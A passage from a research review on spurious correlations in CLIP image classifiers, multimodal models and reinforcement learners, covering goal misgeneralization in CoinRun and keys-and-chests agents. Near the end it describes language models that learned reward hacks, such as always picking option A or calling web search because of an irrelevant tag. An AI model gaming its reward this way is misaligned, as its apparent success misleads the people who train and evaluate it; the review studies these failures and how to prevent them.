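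| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training on the task | 36.6% | 25.7% | 74.0% | 62.1% |
| linear classifier, ERM | 7.9% | 65.9% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| adapter, ERM | 60.8% | 78.4% | 36.1% | 36.7% |
| contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 84.6% |

On CelebA, fitting a linear classifier to the ResNet-50's features raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 94.7% but lowered worst-group accuracy by 62 points. Fitting CLIP to ImageNet also improved its ordinary test score while making it less robust. On Waterbirds, however, fitting a linear classifier to the ViT-L/14's features raised worst-group accuracy by 40 points.

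The ViT-L/14 did better than the ResNet-50 with both ERM methods, especially on Waterbirds. Contrastive adapters reduced its lead on Waterbirds to about three points and put the ResNet-50 ahead on CelebA, so both models' features contained most of the information needed to classify the rare groups. The two networks differ in architecture as well as size, so size alone may not explain the ViT-L/14's large lead on Waterbirds with a linear classifier.

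## Tests built around CLIP's own shortcuts

Many of the test sets on which CLIP did well, most clearly ImageNet-A, target the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. A network trained on captioned web images may have learned different shortcuts that these tests would miss. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* and built a test set, CounterAnimal, based on the mistakes of a CLIP network.

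They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife sightings. After discarding unclear pictures, they labeled each background by hand as snow, water, grass and so on. They then ran the photographs through a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, with ImageNet's 1,000 class names as the possible answers. They kept only the animals for which the network's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, the easy group contains photographs with the background where the network did best, and the hard group contains those with the background where it did worst. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

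The network recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

The hard backgrounds also tend to be rare on the web. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger collection, for "ice bear" and counted 17 images with snow and one with grass among the 100 best matches. Some animals were exceptions. Arctic foxes, for example, appeared slightly more often on grass, their hard background, than on snow.

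### Larger CLIP networks have smaller drops

Every CLIP network tested in the study did worse on the hard group. The table lists, in rough order of size, six that were trained on the same data, LAION-2B. The last column, calculated for this report from the study's figures, is the error rate on the hard group divided by that on the easy group.

| CLIP image encoder | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
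|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 points | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP networks are more robust, and report that this also holds for effective robustness. They left ViT-B/32 out of the size comparison because the network used to choose the photographs had the same design.

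The ratio of error rates suggests a more modest conclusion. From the smallest network to the largest, error rates fell by slightly more than half in both groups, so the hard group still had nearly twice the error rate of the easy one. Larger networks made fewer mistakes of all kinds, which narrows the percentage-point gap between the groups even if the background matters as much as before relative to everything else.

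Better data had a similar effect. For a ViT-L/14, switching the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop only slightly, from 17.6 to 16.0 points. DataComp-1B, which is smaller than LAION-2B but more strictly filtered, reduced it to 9.4 points. The hard group's error rate again stayed at about 1.9 times the easy group's.

### The network that picks the photographs looks worst

Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than many of the CLIP networks, at 15.4 points for a ResNet-50 and 7.7 for a large ConvNeXt. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP has its own shortcuts, which ImageNet networks rely on less.

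Part of the difference comes from overall accuracy. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B both classified about 82% of the easy photographs correctly. On the hard ones, the ResNet-101 scored 68.2% and the CLIP network 66.3%. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and an ImageNet VGG-11, which were both less accurate, scored almost the same as each other on both groups.

A larger problem is that the test is biased against the CLIP network used to build it. Choosing groups by where that network succeeds and fails guarantees that it will show a large drop, and related networks probably will too. Wang and colleagues checked this in an appendix by repeating the procedure with an ImageNet ResNet-50 instead.

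| Network | Drop when CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the groups | Drop when ResNet-50 chose the groups |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 points | 15.8 points |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 10.6 points | 12.4 points |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
| ImageNet ResNet-101 | 13.6 points | 22.9 points |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 points | 12.7 points |

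The ranking of the two families reversed when the ResNet-50 was used to choose the backgrounds, with the ResNet-101 losing more accuracy than the CLIP ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues regard the reversal as a success because it shows that their procedure finds the shortcuts of whichever kind of network it starts from. It also means that neither version of the test can settle whether CLIP or an ImageNet network relies more on backgrounds in general.

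The wording of the class descriptions also affected the selection. The network that made the selection dropped 30.2 points with the original single phrase, "A photo of" followed by the class name, but 23.5 points with the average of OpenAI's 80 phrases.

Comparisons between CLIP networks of different sizes suffer less from this problem, since none of the larger ones was used to choose the photographs. Larger networks also kept an advantage, though a smaller one, when a different network was used to choose them. Among the LAION-2B networks, the drop was 19.7 points for the ViT-B/32 and 12.4 for the ViT-bigG/14.

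### Matching images to captions gives no protection

Wang and colleagues also proved that CLIP's kind of training can produce a shortcut. Their model pairs images with captions through two linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss. As in the 2020 simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, each image has a core and a spurious feature, the spurious one is less noisy, and the model is overparameterized. Let the core feature have an average strength of 1 and a noise variance of $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}$, let the spurious feature have strength $\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}$, and let $p$ be the share of training pairs in which the two agree. When $p$ is close to 1 and the spurious feature is strong enough, the error on images where they disagree is, apart from a vanishing term, at least $1 - \Phi(\kappa)$, with

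$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} + 2 - 2\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}\,p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}})^2\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} + (2\mu_{\mathrm{spu}}\,p - 1)^2\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1. With $p$ close to 1, $\kappa$ is −0.4 and the error is at least 66%, worse than guessing between two classes.

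The theorem does not compare large models with small ones, but it fits the earlier finding that captions were not the source of CLIP's robustness. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning CLIP on pictures in which each class usually had its own background color. The contrastive loss gave no real gain in robustness over ordinary classification, even when the captions named the color.

### How much of the drop is due to backgrounds?

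Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) argue in *Concept Regions Matter* that most of the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal comes from differences between the photographs other than background. For example, a vulture in a tree may have its wings folded and be partly hidden by branches, unlike a vulture in the sky.

Their method groups image patches that the network represents similarly into clusters, such as the bird, the branches and the sky. It then blocks the network's attention to one cluster at a time and measures how far the match between the image and the predicted class name falls. The clusters that lower the match most when blocked supported the prediction. If these overlap mainly with the background, the researchers classify a mistake as background-driven. For the other mistakes, they use GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

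A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% to the background in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, and they attribute 60.4% to confusion between similar classes. These must be percentages of the errors, not of all photographs, because 60.4% is higher than the error rate in either group.

When converted to shares of all photographs, background-driven errors make up 2.0% of the easy group and 3.4% of the hard group. They are therefore about 1.7 times as common in the hard group, although the unconverted percentages are similar. This difference accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups.

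This method probably undercounts the influence of backgrounds because it attributes each mistake entirely to either the animal or its surroundings. Suppose a network mistakes a polar bear on grass for a brown bear, and most of the evidence for "brown bear" comes from the bear's shape. The method would count this as confusion between similar animals, even though the network might have answered correctly if the bear had been on snow.

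### Removing the background

A more direct test is to delete the background and see how much of the gap remains. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, using a separate network to outline every object in a picture. They cut out the animal, placed it on plain gray, enlarged it to fill the frame and classified the result.

For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap between CounterAnimal's two groups shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. Backgrounds could therefore explain up to 43% of the gap for this network, compared with about 10% calculated from Agarwal and colleagues' figures for a ViT-B/16. Enlarging the animal might account for some of the reduction. The rest of the gap must have other causes, and Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs are simply harder by about 8 to 10 points.

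Every CLIP network tested still had a gap of more than 5 points. Removing the background hardly changed the gap for two of them, which stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and about 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, another filtered collection. These two are among the networks that looked most robust on CounterAnimal. They may have already stopped relying on backgrounds, which would leave only the difference in difficulty.

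The same procedure allows a cleaner comparison of network sizes on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. The table gives worst-group accuracy for two of OpenAI's CLIP networks that were not trained on either dataset.

| Dataset and images | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, original | 72.9% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, background removed | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, original | 64.8% | 87.2% |
| UrbanCars, background removed | 100% | 100% |

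Removing the backgrounds shrank the larger network's lead from 11 points to 4 on Waterbirds and from 22 points to zero on UrbanCars. Most of its advantage therefore came from handling distracting backgrounds better, not from recognizing birds or cars better. However, the two networks differ in architecture as well as size. The scores without backgrounds are also somewhat inflated, because each image had several candidate outlines and the researchers used the one that gave the true label the highest probability. When they chose the outline without knowing the label, the ViT-L/14 scored 86.8% on Waterbirds and 95.2% on UrbanCars.

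In Zhang and Ré's Waterbirds tests, the ViT-L/14 did worse than the ResNet-50. On the original Waterbirds, Rubinstein and colleagues matched each picture against the names of individual bird species, then sorted the species into landbirds and waterbirds. Both networks scored far higher this way, and the larger ViT-L/14 did better than the ResNet-50. The choice of class descriptions can apparently change both how robust CLIP looks on Waterbirds and whether the larger network does better or worse.

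### Eighteen networks on edited backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a test set, COVAR, to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture, and used an image-editing model to place every object on 20 backgrounds, producing 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 altered copies of each, with the object smaller, flipped, rotated or seen from another angle, for a total of 396,000. A CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs.

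The paper tests 18 CLIP-type networks. The table shows two series in which the training data stayed the same while the network grew. The background-driven figure must again be a share of errors, not of all pictures, because the paper lists 16.9% for backgrounds and 49.8% for similar classes for the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, which together exceed that network's error rate of 40.3%. The last two columns, calculated for this report, convert the share of errors into a share of all pictures.

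| Network and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, all pictures | Same, with the object shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% | 21.7% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 29.8% |
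| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% | 21.6% |

When objects were at their normal size, larger networks made fewer errors overall than smaller ones, but just as many background-driven errors. This supports Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that size alone does not fix reliance on backgrounds.

The pictures with shrunken objects gave the opposite result. Background-driven errors were much more common there, and they fell steadily as network size increased in both series. A small object gives the network less information, and larger networks may be better at using it. Network size seems to reduce background-driven errors when the core feature is hard to make out, but not much otherwise.

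Networks of similar size can have very different rates of background-driven errors. Of the networks trained on DataComp-1B, the ViT-B/32 made such errors on 10.4% of the pictures with normal-sized objects, while the ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches, made them on 6.3%. OpenAI's versions of the same two designs do not show this difference, so patch size alone may not explain it.

### Looking for shortcuts inside the network

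All of these tests focus on backgrounds. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched for shortcuts of any kind by breaking down the vector that CLIP computes for an image. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few components out of many thousands. Ideally, each component stands for one recognizable thing. They then estimated how much each component adds to the match between an image and a class name.

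To find failures, the researchers looked for images that matched the name of the wrong class. In those images, they flagged any component that contributed more than three standard deviations above its usual contribution to that class. They checked the flagged components by hand and found 57 spurious correlations. Another 175 cases involved ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns, or writing in the picture. They added 50 spurious features of ImageNet that others had already found.

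Dreyer and colleagues measure the chance that a network scores a random true image of the class above a random misleading one. They report that larger CLIP networks consistently did better on this measure, and also when the comparison was with ordinary images of other classes. More detailed class descriptions helped with ambiguous words but made no difference to spurious correlations.

This result depends more on the choice of test cases than it appears to. The researchers found the failures in a ViT-B/16 and then used them to compare it with other networks, which puts the ViT-B/16 at a disadvantage. Their largest network, a ViT-H/14, was also trained on different data. The comparison between a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-L/14, both trained on DataComp, avoids these two problems, but the networks differ in patch size.

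The findings may also be compatible with COVAR's. Larger networks got better at rejecting both ordinary wrong images and misleading ones, so their progress could be the same general gain in accuracy that COVAR recorded. The measure does not show whether they improved more on spurious correlations than on everything else.

Dreyer and colleagues also found that linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were less robust to spurious correlations than classification by matching images to class names. They trained one such classifier on a medical version of CLIP to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Adding red to the images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%, because it treated redness as a sign of harmless skin. Randomly varying the redness component of the training vectors reduced this drop from about 21 points to 5. Like last-layer retraining, this fix left the image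 encoder unchanged.

### Multimodal language models

Many multimodal language models use a CLIP network to process images, so they could inherit its shortcuts. They could also have shortcuts that involve the question, so *MM-SpuBench* (2024) splits both the image and the text into core, spurious and irrelevant parts. *SpurLens* lists spurious cues for individual objects, such as teething toys for pacifiers and canals for gondolas.

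Wang and colleagues tested two such models on CounterAnimal, with 20 possible answers per photograph. Accuracy dropped by only 8.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 10.0 for LLaVA-1.5. But the models correctly classified only 48.0% and 40.1% of the easy photographs, respectively, so these small drops don't show that they are robust.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a broader test from multiple-choice questions about everyday pictures. In a typical example, a person holding an umbrella in sunshine can lead a model to answer that it is raining. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these mistakes as possible results of a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those.

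For each of the 194 correlations, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a correlation only if at least one of three leading models did at least 30 points worse with the feature present. This left 124 correlations, each with one original image and ten generated ones. The table gives accuracy for some of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
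|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than random guessing on the original pictures, partly because the researchers kept only questions where GPT-4o had already favored the wrong answer. The generated pictures allow a fairer comparison between models, and most models did badly on those too. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

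Size had no consistent effect. On the original pictures, the larger Llama model got eight fewer questions right than the smaller one, and the larger Qwen model got five more. Both differences are within the noise. In a second experiment by Yang and colleagues, again with plain prompting, the smaller Llama model scored 29.8% on the generated pictures, compared with 42.6% in the first. That change is bigger than any difference between the two sizes.

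Warning the models about misleading features helped more. When Yang and colleagues told them to describe any such features before answering, GPT-4o rose from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original pictures, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning did little for the Qwen and Llama models, but GPT-4o gained about 9 points.

Training on counterexamples had the largest effect. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on some of the correlations and tested it on others. Training on the original pictures raised its accuracy on the unseen correlations from 35.2% to 45.6%, and training on ten times as many generated pictures raised it to 78.4%. Each test set contained only about 25 questions, but the gain from the generated pictures is too large to be noise.

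Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking past the most obvious cue. However, its overall performance fell by 14%, and they infer that models depend on such shortcuts for some of their ordinary success. Alternatively, the model may have learned to avoid obvious answers because they were wrong in nearly every training example. That habit would help on unseen questions with misleading cues and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Training on an even mixture of pictures with misleading and reliable cues would help separate the two explanations, since avoiding the obvious answer would no longer improve accuracy during training.

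## Reinforcement learners that pursued the wrong object

Image classifiers learn from examples that come with the right answer. A reinforcement learner gets no answers. It is an agent that acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called a reward when certain things happen. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so that the agent collects more reward. Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the future reward to expect from a situation $s$:

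$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When $\gamma$ is 0.999, a guaranteed reward of 10 that is 100 steps away is worth about 9.05 now. In the game experiments below, one network produces both the policy (the "actor") and the value function (the "critic"). The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the agent does not use them to choose its actions.

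### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and other hazards to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they want.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but pursues something other than what the reward was for. Dying or getting stuck would instead be a failure of capability.

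The coin is the core feature, and the end of the level is the spurious one. They coincided in every training level, so there was no minority group, and the reward favored neither. The coin still had some influence on the agents, which missed it less often than a policy would if it could not see the coin and collected it only by accident.

### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying how many of the training levels had the coin at a random position. Varying that number is the closest counterpart in reinforcement learning to changing the size of a minority group. They tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it reached the end without the coin.

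Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced these failures, and moving it in more levels reduced them further. The same experiments are described in a post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. A reader commenting on the post estimated that the 2% change cut the failures by about two thirds, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin was moved in more levels.

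If this experiment also used 100,000 training levels, the 2% with a randomly placed coin amount to 2,000 levels. The agent must have learned about the coin from fewer levels than that, because a randomly placed coin sometimes lies on the path the agent would take anyway. Minority groups make up 5% of Waterbirds, and models given ordinary training still make many errors on them. These percentages don't show that reinforcement learners need fewer counterexamples, because 5% of Waterbirds is only 240 images, whereas each CoinRun level supplies many frames.

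Moving every coin a little also breaks the correlation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and then spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. An agent trained on these levels could collect coins anywhere in a new level.

The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Widening the region in which the cheese could appear during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

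### What the value function responded to

An agent's behavior doesn't reveal which features its value function has learned. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already examined this in a CoinRun agent of their own. They split the network at a hidden layer, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is the layer's activations for a frame $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network. They then divided the value among the activations:

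$$\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha \;\odot\; A(x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry. The entries of the result add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, the difference between the value and a baseline in which every activation is zero. Grouping the activations into a few components produced recognizable detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Coins usually raised the value, and hazards lowered it. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin.

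To check the detectors, Hilton and colleagues removed the one for buzzsaws by editing the network's weights. Buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

When jbkjr and Langosco ran Hilton and colleagues' published network on levels with randomly placed coins, it ignored the coins too, although this analysis might suggest that it would go after them. In the new levels, the coin generally no longer contributed to the value.

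Hilton and colleagues had given a reason to be cautious about such attributions. Every training level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so training determines only their combined effect on the value. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The first two rows of the table give their example, and the third adds a value function that depends only on the wall.

| Points for coin | Points for wall | Both visible | Coin only | Wall only |
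|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three are equally accurate in training and disagree as soon as someone moves the coin.

Langosco and colleagues compared their agent's value function across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This matches the third row. The end of the level, and probably the wall there, was thus a spurious value feature. The critic assigned it value because it had accompanied reward in training, though it no longer led to reward.

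The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. But in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Correcting the value function might therefore not be enough to correct the behavior.

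The comparison using Hilton and colleagues' network is weaker evidence than the 950 images. Hilton commented on the post that the test levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, which lacks the squares that show the agent's speed. The coin detector might also have kept some influence but dropped out of the analysis, because jbkjr and Langosco chose the most important components again on the new levels.

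### More levels of the same kind

Hilton and colleagues also varied the number of training levels, always with the coin at the end. They trained two agents for each number, and two researchers judged what share of the features they could interpret. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
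| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

When the agent was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly throughout an episode and depended on irrelevant background objects. The agent had apparently memorized how long each level takes. With more levels, it had to recognize the objects in the game. The researchers judged interpretability subjectively and describe those judgments as mainly illustrative, but the improvement on new levels is clear.

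Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end. The variety of levels made the agents competent, but they still ran past the coin when it was elsewhere, because no training level had distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Training on a much smaller number of levels with moved coins did far more to teach the agents to pursue the coin.

### Keys that no longer open anything

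In CoinRun, the end of the level merely accompanies the reward, but in a second game, keys and chests, the keys help the agent get it. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one to open each chest, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests.

In training, keys were scarce, so collecting every key worked well. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still made detours to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. The delay lowers the discounted reward, since a chest opened later is worth less.

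Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because keys appear more often than rewards. They did not examine the value function in this game. Valuing keys would have been correct in training, and the agent's mistake in the test was to keep collecting them when there were too few chests to use them on.

### Training on levels where the agent does badly

To move coins deliberately, someone has to know that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that finds such levels automatically. It uses the regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, which is the gap between the best possible expected reward and what the policy gets:

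$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the levels. A policy that always goes to the corner could earn the full reward on the other 99% and none on these, so its average would be only 0.01 below the optimum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, showing that the failure is possible but not how likely it is.

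Minimax regret instead selects the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels. Against the corner policy, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret can be as high as 1. Having the adversary maximize regret rather than minimize reward stops it from choosing unsolvable levels. The researchers prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. Group DRO, which trains classifiers to do well on their worst group, uses a similar idea but requires group labels.

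Two practical methods approximate the adversary. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes slightly edited copies of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both methods in three maze games. Across the tests, the share of levels that separate the true goal from the misleading one ranged from 0.001% to 10%.

With a fixed mix, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the game with cheese in the corner and in a version of keys and chests. In a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that 2% prevented the failure in CoinRun, but this is slightly overstated, since Langosco and colleagues found that moving more coins helped further.

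Both regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner game. When given the exact regret, the method with edited levels worked in all three games even at 0.001%. Computing the exact regret requires a program that can solve each level, which is rarely available outside simple games. The usual estimate replaces the best possible reward with the highest reward the agent has achieved on that level.

That estimate failed in keys and chests, where the method with edited levels did worse than a fixed mix. When chests are rare, an agent is unlikely to get a high reward by luck, so its best past result can be far below what is possible. The estimated regret is then low on the levels the agent most needs. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimate that identifies challenging levels better, which might help.

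When the original mix had no separating levels, the approach succeeded only if the edits could create some. If the reward is wrong in the rare levels, training more on them will reinforce the wrong behavior.

### When several features fit the reward

If the training levels leave the goal ambiguous, something else must determine which feature the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for color over shape.

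Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They found that the agents' preference came from learning to detect the object through one of the screen's color channels, and that which channel they used was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the preference.

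Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach one colored shape, or one and then another, and tested them on pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than color. After the second stage of training, agents still valued the features they had learned to value in the first, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less. An easy spurious feature similarly slows a classifier's learning of a core feature.

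Those second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so the agents never encountered an old feature without a reward. The persistence might be weaker if they had.

Similar shortcuts appear in language models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose that position rather than the correct answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They added an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index entry to every factual question. On new school-level mathematics problems, the agent searched the web 0.9% of the time without the tag and 40.1% with it. Its accuracy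 hardly changed, so testing only its answers would not have revealed the problem.

Code-like tags attached to the mathematics problems had little effect on how often the agent ran code for factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed flat, so the agent had learned to use only one of its tools well. They suggest that more capable agents may be more prone to such shortcuts, but their evidence is one tool that the agent mastered and one that it did not. The wording of the tag also mattered, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. Penalizing each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary almost eliminated the extra searches.

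### Larger networks and scores on new levels

No published study appears to have varied the size of a reinforcement learner's network while measuring which object the agent pursues. The studies that vary size measure scores on new levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced a set of 16 games including CoinRun, doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in each layer, giving about 4 and 16 times as many parameters. The larger networks learned from less experience and scored significantly higher on new levels. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024) also reports better scores from larger networks on these games, but says they are more prone to memorizing repetitive data. Scores also depend on the network's design. In *Impoola* (2025), a modified network with 35% fewer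 parameters than the standard one scored 17% higher on new levels.

These scores cannot show which goal an agent learned. In standard CoinRun, the coin is at the end of the new levels too, so an agent that runs to the wall scores as well as one that looks for the coin.

A better score could even come with a worse outcome. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that predicts the resulting reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the first model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal. A larger network might improve both models or only the first.

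The missing experiment would repeat the moved-coin series with networks of several widths. It would have to count missed coins separately from deaths, because a small network that rarely reaches the end of a level has few chances to run past the coin and could appear to pursue the coin more reliably than it does.

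## Does the supervised evidence carry over to learned value?

Until someone runs that experiment, predictions about larger reinforcement learners have to rely partly on results from classifiers. Value functions and classifiers are both networks that learn to predict something from an input, and most of the terms used for classifiers have counterparts for value functions.

| Classifier | Value function |
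|---|---|
| photograph | situation in a game |
| label | future reward |
| core feature: the bird | whatever makes the reward reachable: a key together with a chest to open |
| spurious feature: the background | a feature that accompanied reward: a key, or the wall at the end of a level |
| group: one kind of bird on one background | type of situation: holding a key with or without a chest left |
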